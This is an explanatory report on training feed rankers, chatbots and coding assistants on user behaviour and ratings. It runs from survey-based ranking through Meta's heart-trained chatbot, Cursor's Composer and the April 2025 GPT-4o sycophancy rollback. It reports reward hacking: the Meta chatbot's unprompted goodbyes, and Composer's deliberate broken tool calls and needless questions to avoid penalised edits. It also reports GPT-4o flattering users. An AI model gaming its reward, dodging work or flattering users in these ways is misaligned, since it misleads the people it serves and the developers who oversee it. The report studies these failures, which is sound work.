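A later Kuaishou test suggests that better use of behavioural data can achieve some of what surveys are meant to add. Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, start from the observation that behavioural signals often contradict each other, as when someone watches a video to the end but doesn't like or share it. Their ranker gives each video a score $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma^2$, and the probability that video $i$ should rank above video $j$ is

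$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. With a one-point lead, the probability is 84% if each variance is 0.5 and 69% if each is 2. In training, the most uncertain pairs in a batch receive a weight of 2 and the least uncertain receive none.

Giving uncertain pairs more weight is the opposite of precision weighting, which gives noisy evidence less weight. Shao and colleagues argue that the ranker learns little from easy pairs, on which all the signals agree. But behaviour is also most misleading on the uncertain pairs. In three million samples, uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the gap between the behavioural ranking and questionnaire answers. The extra weight could therefore have made the ranker worse.

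When the researchers added the method to EASQ, the share of cases with a favoured video at the top rose from 48.5% to 53.1%, without any additional survey answers. In a seven-day live test, watch time was 0.22% higher and likes were 1.35% higher than with EASQ. The live test measured only behaviour and button reactions, so it doesn't show whether viewers reported being more satisfied.

### Asking about interests or about coming back

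Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a simpler way to add a survey. Facebook asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, and converts each answer to yes or no. A small model learns to predict the result from the main ranker's predictions and some additional features. Facebook then modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one.

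When Facebook's earlier rules for guessing people's interests identified a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A new model raised this to 63.2% and found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

*Retentive Relevance*, by other researchers at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), compared this question with two others, one asking whether the video was worth the viewer's time and one asking how likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries, including answers about videos people had skipped.

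A model that used only behaviour and background data predicted with 78.0% accuracy whether someone would return the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised accuracy to 83.0%, while neither of the other answers made a significant difference. This is consistent with the Facebook Reels result, since better-matched videos could bring people back even if a single answer about one video does little to predict who will return the next day.

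For the live test, the researchers trained a model to predict how users would answer the question about returning. They boosted a video if the predicted probability of a positive answer was above 76%, demoted it if the probability was below 38%, and otherwise left its score alone. Over 14 days, "not interested" presses fell by 2.6% and skips by 0.19%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004% to 0.056%, so the effect on retention could be close to zero. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results do not establish longer-run value to users.

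The question about returning predicts retention well partly because it is itself about retention. Someone who opens the app out of habit can honestly answer "very likely". If a platform chooses a survey question because it predicts return visits, it gets a better forecast, but the survey loses some of the independence that made it a useful check on behaviour.

### Early results that reversed

The best evidence about lasting effects comes from holdouts, in which a platform withholds a change from a small random group of users for months or years. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos looked like a mistake after three weeks, when watch time was down 0.5%, but no longer did after three months. Kuaishou measured EASQ's gain in watch time, which was about as large as that initial loss, after only a week.

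Facebook ran the opposite experiment, removing many of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The biggest effects came from the terms that demoted clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with post views up about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

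If Facebook had decided based on the first month, it would have removed its protection against clickbait. People may click on clickbait and tabloid videos for a while before they tire of them. This would explain both companies' results, but neither test shows the reason directly. Cunningham and colleagues take YouTube's figures and Facebook's two-year result from books and give no margins of error.

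The quality scores in both cases come from paid raters, classifiers or fixed rules, and may not reflect what each viewer would say. Several companies at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that at least one of their models of survey answers was associated with long-term retention, but the researchers found no clear public evidence of this. The Meta and Kuaishou tests have since added public evidence for periods of up to two weeks.

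Early results can also show the right direction of an effect but understate its size. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed, their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. A similar test in 2020 found an average drop of 20% over three months. Behavioural predictions help keep people on a platform, so a company that replaced them with ratings alone would take a large commercial risk.

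Companies have a reason to wait for long-term results. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), their leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a lot of engagement to get more daily users. But engineers will change the ranker many times in two years, so a two-year holdout may end up testing a rule that no longer matters much.

### "Worth your time" and predicted dislikes

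In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook also ranked political posts partly by users' predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey. Views of misinformation fell by 12%. Bakhshi and colleagues found that this survey question did not help to predict next-day return, so a team looking only for an immediate gain in retention might have rejected the change.

In 2022 Facebook tried using a model to predict how likely each viewer was to dislike a post, and fed the prediction into its ranker. Users gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones, so the company also trained the model on a milder form of objection, closing a post with the X in its corner.

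| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| "Worth your time" | +3.3% |
| "Helps to understand political issues" | +3.9% |
| "Leads to useful political discussions" | +4.3% |
| Viral inflammatory content | 8–10% lower |

This is stronger evidence than a rise in the rating a model was trained to predict. People who close a post usually want to get rid of it, while survey respondents said whether posts were useful. A ranker that had only learned to avoid clicks on the X button might not have improved the survey answers. But those clicks and the survey answers are both explicit ratings and could share a bias, such as a dislike of unwelcome but accurate news.

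### Changing whose behaviour counts

A platform can also reduce the influence of its most active users without using ratings. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that William Brady and colleagues tested this on the social network Bluesky during the 2024 US election. For eight weeks, 2,000 users who identified as Democrats or Republicans received one of three feeds at random. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", demoted people who post unusually often.

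Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The diversified feed showed less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. But the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so an A/B test that counted only those actions would have shown little difference between the feeds.

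The reason the diversified feed worked is less clear. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says the feed showed less from the loudest accounts without judging content, and quotes Brady to that effect. Northwestern's account says the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If so, the drop in toxicity was partly a direct result of the feed's design, although the increase in enjoyment was not. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may differ on other platforms.

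A larger experiment found that people can rate their experience slightly worse even when a feed has social benefits. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. Five rankers promoted material such as constructive posts or reliable news. Most scored posts with language models or similar classifiers and did not use the participants' own ratings.

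Averaged over all five, hostility between political sides fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. People's reported experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations.

The worse experiences came mainly from two rankers, one that added news and one that showed politicians and groups departing from political stereotypes. The researchers suggest that negative news and challenges to people's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that these rankers may have displaced posts people valued. A platform that trained on reported experience would have moved away from both. Yet the news ranker was also one of two that significantly reduced hostility, a benefit that neither time on the site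 nor satisfaction would have captured.

### Why well-being rarely moves

The five rankers combined had no detectable effect on well-being. This is typical of ranking experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

Effects this small require very large surveys. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a platform needs answers from about 6,300 people in each group. For a difference of 0.01, it needs about 157,000. If only 2% of users answered, detecting the smaller difference would mean sending the survey to nearly eight million people in each group.

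In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a change that favoured interactions between friends and family, using a six-month holdout for comparison. It found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey would usually have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably smaller. The change increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction with the product by 0.5%.

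Narrower questions are more likely to show a change. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, users' reports of feeling worse after comparing themselves with others fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. Participants at the workshop had similarly found it easier to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers than to make teenagers happier overall.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned active X users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction.

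As in the simulated therapy chats, a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. Diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. For this reason, researchers working on YouTube's recommender have tried to reduce the unhealthy content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than by the average user.

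## Live experiments with chatbots and coding assistants

Training a chatbot or coding assistant on users' reactions can change what it writes, whereas a feed ranker only chooses among posts that other people have made. Companies have published a few live tests of assistants trained this way. Several of these tests measure success by the same reaction used in training, which makes any improvement hard to interpret.

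### Chai's early training on engagement

In 2023 the chatbot company Chai tried to replace paid labellers with its users' behaviour. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an app where people talk to characters playing friends, mentors or fictional heroes. For each message, a language model wrote four replies and a small reward model picked the one to send. The researchers trained one reward model to predict whether the user would keep talking, another to predict whether they would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third to predict both. They tested each on a separate group of new users for 30 days, and a further group used the chatbot without a reward model.

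| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the last two are fairly close. But the model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest gain in retention.

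Chai also asked for a rating of one to four stars on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted three stars or more lengthened conversations by 9.8%, but one that predicted four stars had no clear effect. Irvine and colleagues concluded that ratings were much less effective than behaviour, but they tested the star models only on conversation length. By that measure, predicting requests for a new reply also looked weak, although it doubled the retention gain of the model that predicted further conversation. They suggested combining stars with behaviour but did not test this.

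Longer conversations and return visits may not be good for the user either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of people who often used chatbots heavily. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. This is only a correlation, but a chatbot rewarded for longer conversations could learn to flirt. Chai's follow-up paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), acknowledges that retention may not match what a company wants to measure, and proposes time spent per visitor as another measure.

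### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues trained Meta's AI chatbot on heart reactions in 2025. Users leave a heart by pressing and holding on a reply, and about 0.1% of replies receive one. Hearts are explicit ratings, but the researchers used retention, a behavioural measure, to decide which button to train on.

One analysis compared the reactions people gave on their first day with whether they were active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how much they used the chatbot on the first day. When the rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate went with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds.

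People who already liked the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would bring anyone back. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate, while the largest rise Meta later achieved was from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies. If hearts did cause people to return, and the first-day rate is the share of replies with a heart, that rise would increase the odds of returning by about 0.02%. A change in the chatbot's tone could have affected retention in other ways, but the published results of the live test don't include retention.

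### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. They trained it on a million replies, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and raised the share with hearts to 10%. Replies without a heart counted as negative examples, including proper refusals and good answers to people who never use the button. As a result, the model penalised refusals. On new conversations, it scored a reply with a heart higher than one without in about 85% of pairs. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

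The researchers also checked the heart model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version went live. They concluded that Meta could use the score to block any version likely to receive fewer hearts.

Later work at Meta gives a reason for caution. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicts whether someone will return to an assistant within six hours, and compared its predictions with week-long engagement in live experiments. The predicted direction was wrong in 31 of 113 comparisons from eight new experiments. All 31 errors came from the 35 comparisons between assistants of different capability levels. The researchers removed these errors by also using other information about the assistants, especially which one had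 the higher capability level.

Han and colleagues had an easier task because they checked their model's score against hearts, the same signal it was trained to predict. But none of the ten earlier chatbot versions they compared had been trained to raise that score, so the 0.95 correlation doesn't show how well the score predicts hearts after such training. In the two versions they did train this way, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%.

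### More hearts, less help

For the live test, Han and colleagues combined the heart model with models of helpfulness and safety trained on annotators' judgements. They trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to hearts. Each answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
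| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The researchers report the changes in helpfulness as falls of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because only the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores matter. With a gap of 0.07, a judge would prefer the more helpful answer about 52% of the time, and with a gap of 0.25, about 56%. That loss is modest, but fresh human judgements might have shown a larger one, because the helpfulness model used to measure it also supplied rewards during training.

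Unsafe answers increased by 1.4 percentage points at the lower weight and no further at the higher one. The annotator-trained safety model may have limited the increase, though the researchers give no margins of error for these figures. Most of the visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

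### Why saying goodbye paid

The chatbot also began to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye each time. In another example, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues found obvious reward hacking only at the higher weight, but the share of replies containing "bye" had already nearly tripled at the lower weight.

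People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation that has gone well. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The heart may have been for the whole conversation, but the training method attributed it to the last reply. The method also scored each reply separately, so it did not penalise the chatbot for ending a conversation early.

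Goodbyes probably account for only a small part of the increase in hearts. If unprompted goodbyes also earned hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%, far less than the 28% increase. Other friendly closing remarks may have contributed, and the cheerful tone probably contributed more.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. They expect the helpfulness model to penalize a goodbye only when the user isn't leaving, but they did not test this. The minimum helpfulness score would have to apply to each answer, because goodbyes appear in fewer than 3% of replies and would barely affect an average. Even then, pleasant but false answers could still be rewarded if the helpfulness model scored them highly.

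A behavioural signal might also have helped. A sudden goodbye can earn a heart, but it also makes the user less likely to continue, so a reward for continued conversation, like the one used in Chai's experiments, would have discouraged it. But such a reward would also favour flirtation, or anything else that makes the conversation hard to leave.

### How certain are Meta's gains?

Each group had a million prompts. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts, a rate of 0.1%, and the other two versions received about 1,097 and 1,280. Han and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger.

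The analysis treated every prompt as independent, but one user can leave many hearts. If everyone who left hearts left exactly two, the variance would double and the interval for the smaller gain would run from −3% to 22%. The larger gain would remain statistically significant until each of those users left about nine hearts.

An experiment at Google gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether thumbs-down presses are independent. Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, studied an assistant that designs app screens and web pages from written requests. Users pressed thumbs-down 430 times in the control group and 366 times in the test group. If those presses were independent, the drop would be statistically significant. But the platform's own interval, based on groups of users, was wider and included zero. Its width implies about two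 and a half times the variance of independent presses.

If the same were true of Meta's hearts, the interval would run from −4% to 24% for the smaller gain and from 13% to 43% for the larger one. Hearts and thumbs-down may cluster differently, so these intervals are only a guide. There is good evidence that the higher weight increased hearts, but only weak evidence that the lower weight, which Han and colleagues preferred, did.

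### When ratings and usage disagree

The Google experiment also tracked both kinds of signal. Zhang and colleagues added a planning step to make the assistant's designs more varied. They did not train it on feedback, but they measured how users responded to 3.39 million tasks over 54 days.

| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down per 1,000 screens | −14.6% | −32.8% to +3.5% |
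| Conversations with a request for a correction | +0.4% | −2.0% to +2.7% |
| Daily active users | −1.3% | −2.5% to −0.1% |

A company would lean towards keeping the change if it relied on ratings, and against it if it relied on usage. Neither result is strong, because people gave only 6,112 ratings of any kind and the researchers compared many measures without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one measure could easily appear significant by chance.

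The new step also made the assistant slower and caused more server errors, so some people may have left for those reasons rather than because of the designs. In Chai's tests, one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. A developer who trains a model on usage data could mistake the effect of a slow server for users' judgement of the answers.

### A failed update to Meta's characters

Meta used ratings and behaviour together in its character chatbots, which people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. The main reward came from annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging. Models that predicted user reactions, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes, played a smaller part.

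The researchers tested each chatbot release on live users for seven days. They measured how regularly people used it and how much active users did with it. Seven of the eight releases increased engagement. The exception, version 12, left regular use almost unchanged and reduced activity among active users by 2.9%.

Before the release of version 12, a reward model for user conversations rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, for internal test conversations, rated the new replies higher only 43.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for the first reward model. They now treat a large gap between the two models' win rates as a warning and try to keep win rates below 65%. That limit is based on a few releases, so it may not hold for other products.

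Predicted user reactions gave no clear warning. In a small study, predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation largely agreed with the annotators' reward model and trended upwards from version 7 to version 12. Adding such predictions therefore gives developers little protection against errors they share with the reward model.

Nie and colleagues decided against using the reaction models as direct rewards. Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a useful clarifying question and gave it to the final answer. They also gave it at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common, much as users of Meta's assistant did with hearts. Some kinds of conversation attracted far more positive reactions than others, so a reward model could score well by recognising a romantic role-play instead of judging the reply. The researchers used predicted reactions only to help choose examples for an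 earlier stage of training, where a model imitates selected replies.

This reduced the influence of unreliable reactions, but the goal of the whole process was still engagement. The live tests caught a version that people used less, but they would not have shown whether a version made people use the chatbots more than was good for them.

### What counts as useful code

Coding assistants seem to have a clearer behavioural signal, because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. GitHub trained Copilot to get as many suggestions accepted as possible. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to count how many suggested characters programmers accepted and kept. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then wrote overlong suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub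 added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

An acceptance rate can also rise because an assistant makes fewer suggestions. The version of Cursor Tab that Jackson and colleagues trained on accepted and rejected suggestions made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. That looks like a real improvement, unless the accepted suggestions also became shorter.

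Microsoft has since taken a different approach with Copilot, using a language model to grade suggestions during training and users' behaviour to test the result (*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, 2026). In a live test, the new system reduced dismissed suggestions per user by about 10%, but this was not statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. Programmers also kept slightly less of the suggested code, but that difference was not significant either. In another test, the engineers left the model unchanged but stopped showing suggestions that users had already ignored, and dismissals fell by 22%. If they had been training on dismissals, they might have mistaken the effect of this change to the editor for an improvement in the model.

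### A new Cursor model every five hours

In 2026, Cursor applied its method to Composer, a more capable assistant that can read files, run commands and edit a whole coding project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer on the responses of people using it for work. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, from these sessions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. If the new version passes the company's tests, Cursor releases it and repeats the process.

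The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The engineers want this speed so they can train each version on reactions to its own output. Reactions to an older version are less informative about the current one's mistakes, and training on them makes over-optimisation more likely.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both signals come from ordinary use, although a complaint can be as deliberate as a rating. It is encouraging that both improved, because someone might keep an edit for lack of time and still complain about it. But response times also fell by 10.3%, which may have pleased users regardless of the code's quality. Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error, the number of users or the length of the test, and they don't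 publish the reward formula.

Complaints also need some interpretation. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels professional developers' replies to a coding assistant. It records whether each reply is negative and, separately, whether the criticism is fair. If the assistant followed its instructions correctly but the user objected, the reply is labelled negative but unreasonable. This label could prevent an assistant from learning to avoid correct work that annoys people, provided the language model judges fairness well.

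### Broken commands and needless questions

Composer learned to exploit two gaps in its reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. The engineers discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks. Its average reward is 0.6. If it makes a broken tool call on each of the other 20 and those calls are discarded from the data, the average rises to 1, although users get no more help. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

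Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty by writing no code. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward gave the agent no incentive to stop asking and start work. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. The engineers noticed this while monitoring the system and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. They have not published the new formula.

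This second hack could even raise the share of edits that users keep. Suppose an agent makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 70, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 10, for an overall share of 80%. If the agent replaces every risky edit with a question, the share rises to 87.5%, but users lose ten edits they would have kept. The published figures for Cursor Tab are enough to check for this problem. For Composer's A/B test, Jackson and colleagues report the change in the share of edits kept but not the change in the number.

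### Do real users expose hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Users trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. Cursor later reported unexpected reward hacking in simulated training, on the artificial tasks it used to train Composer 2.5, where passing a set of tests earned the reward.

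The argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition they state themselves. Both of Composer's hacks worked because the reward failed to do this. The broken tool calls never entered the training data, so users' reactions to them could not correct the model. Engineers noticed the needless questions in live use because they were monitoring how often the agent edited code, but the reward alone would not have stopped the pattern.

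At Meta, training on users' heart reactions encouraged a reward hack in which the model said unwanted goodbyes. Users had given hearts to goodbyes in the original conversations, and hearts increased in the live test as the unwanted goodbyes spread. The researchers found the problem by reading replies and counting words. Version 12 of the character chatbots is a better example of users exposing a fault, because people used it less even though the reward model scored it higher. The researchers could detect that fault from engagement because they measured engagement separately from the reward.

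Programmers can also notice a bad answer more easily than most chatbot users, because they can readily tell when code doesn't run and they still have a task to finish. Cursor says it usually receives feedback within an hour of an edit, which is soon enough to catch a crash but often too soon to catch a security flaw. Someone chatting for company has no comparable test and may see nothing wrong with a warm goodbye.

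Developers can detect a particular reward hack by tracking a measure that the hack would make worse. For Meta's chatbot, they could count conversations that end straight after a greeting, since a person who says hello usually wants to say something else. That count would not reveal flattery, because flattery gives people a reason to keep talking.

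## What a deployment failure showed: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. This version had done well on both kinds of feedback in its live test, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of what happened and journalists later interviewed staff.

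### From candidate to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updated ChatGPT by testing many small changes to the training process separately, then combining them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked it. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

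Before launch, the model did well on most offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. A small A/B test, which tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, suggested that people liked it. Experienced staff tried the model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it.

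For their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. The version that did best with users was known internally as HH. By then, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company.

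OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night, engineers edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

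### How small changes can add up

Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what that signal measured. The company thought the thumbs reward had probably amplified the problem, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the score difference by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering answer. Training uses the KL penalty described earlier, with $\beta = 0.2$, and the starting model gives the two answers equally often.

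| Changes included | Honest answer's lead | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 4.7% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 27% |
| All three | −0.2 | 73% |

Engineers who tested any one change alone would find only a small increase in flattery, which they might miss or accept. After a failed launch, removing any one of the three changes would cut flattery from 73% to 27%, so whichever they removed first would look like the main cause. To separate the effects, they would have to train a model with each of the eight combinations of changes and repeat the runs to allow for chance.

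OpenAI's account includes no experiment of this kind, or even a simpler one that removed only the thumbs reward. The company called its diagnosis an "early assessment". It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The article doesn't describe the tests behind this finding, so it is unclear whether the teams had ruled out the other changes as causes.

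The version OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. The company had released it in late March and didn't go back further because that would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The new thumbs reward therefore can't have caused all of ChatGPT's flattery that spring. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs data as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, so earlier training on user feedback may have contributed.

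The overlap between versions also makes it hard to say how much harm HH did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths. But HH was fully released for only a few days, and OpenAI's leaders had been receiving worrying emails from enthralled users since March. The cases are therefore evidence of a wider problem with ChatGPT and can't be blamed on the April update alone.

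### Two favourable measures and a feeling that something was off

The update had done well on OpenAI's measurements, but some testers had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI chose to launch it anyway, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but the reporting suggests OpenAI had a more specific warning than it acknowledged.

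How much the A/B test should have counted depends on how often a flattering model would pass it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of candidate updates are good and the other 30% are too flattering. Good updates pass the A/B test 90% of the time. Experts feel uneasy about 20% of good updates and 70% of flattering ones. An update that passes but makes the experts uneasy then has a 75% chance of being good if flattering updates pass 20% of the time, but only a 43% chance if they pass 80% of the time.

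OpenAI did not know which of these cases it was in. People in several experiments preferred flattering advice, so the pass rate for flattering models could be high. If so, the agreement between ratings and return visits should have done little to ease the experts' concerns.

OpenAI had some reason to launch the update despite its staff's doubts. People who adjust a chatbot's tone all day may find fault with most new versions, and a company that gave them a veto would sometimes put their taste above its users'. This case became famous because the staff were right, but OpenAI has not published how often their doubts turned out to be justified. The company could also have delayed the launch and tested specifically for sycophancy, for which its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation in 2022.

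It is also unclear why the public release exposed a problem the A/B test had missed. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have disliked flattery more than most people did. They could also explain what they disliked, which a thumbs-down doesn't show. OpenAI said it monitored user feedback and usage over the weekend but published no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether ratings or return visits ever became unfavourable to HH.

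### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. The longer account made more specific promises:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a launch even if A/B tests looked good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the launch process, and hands-on testing would count for more.
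- Some updates would go through an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users could give feedback before release.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Neither statement promised to stop training on thumbs data. Long-term satisfaction may also be difficult to measure. Return visits would be a poor measure of it, because people came back to HH more often. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a good reason not to treat more use as a sign of greater satisfaction, although it doesn't prove that heavy use harmed people, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often.

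OpenAI targeted sycophancy more directly in its next major model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On offline tests, where lower is better, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

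These are large reductions, and the second result comes from real conversations. OpenAI had added a signal meant to measure sycophancy, an error that thumbs ratings and return visits could share. But a sycophancy score is also a proxy. A model might learn to avoid obvious praise while still agreeing too readily, and a scorer that mainly detected praise would miss this. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the percentages don't show how many sycophantic answers remained.

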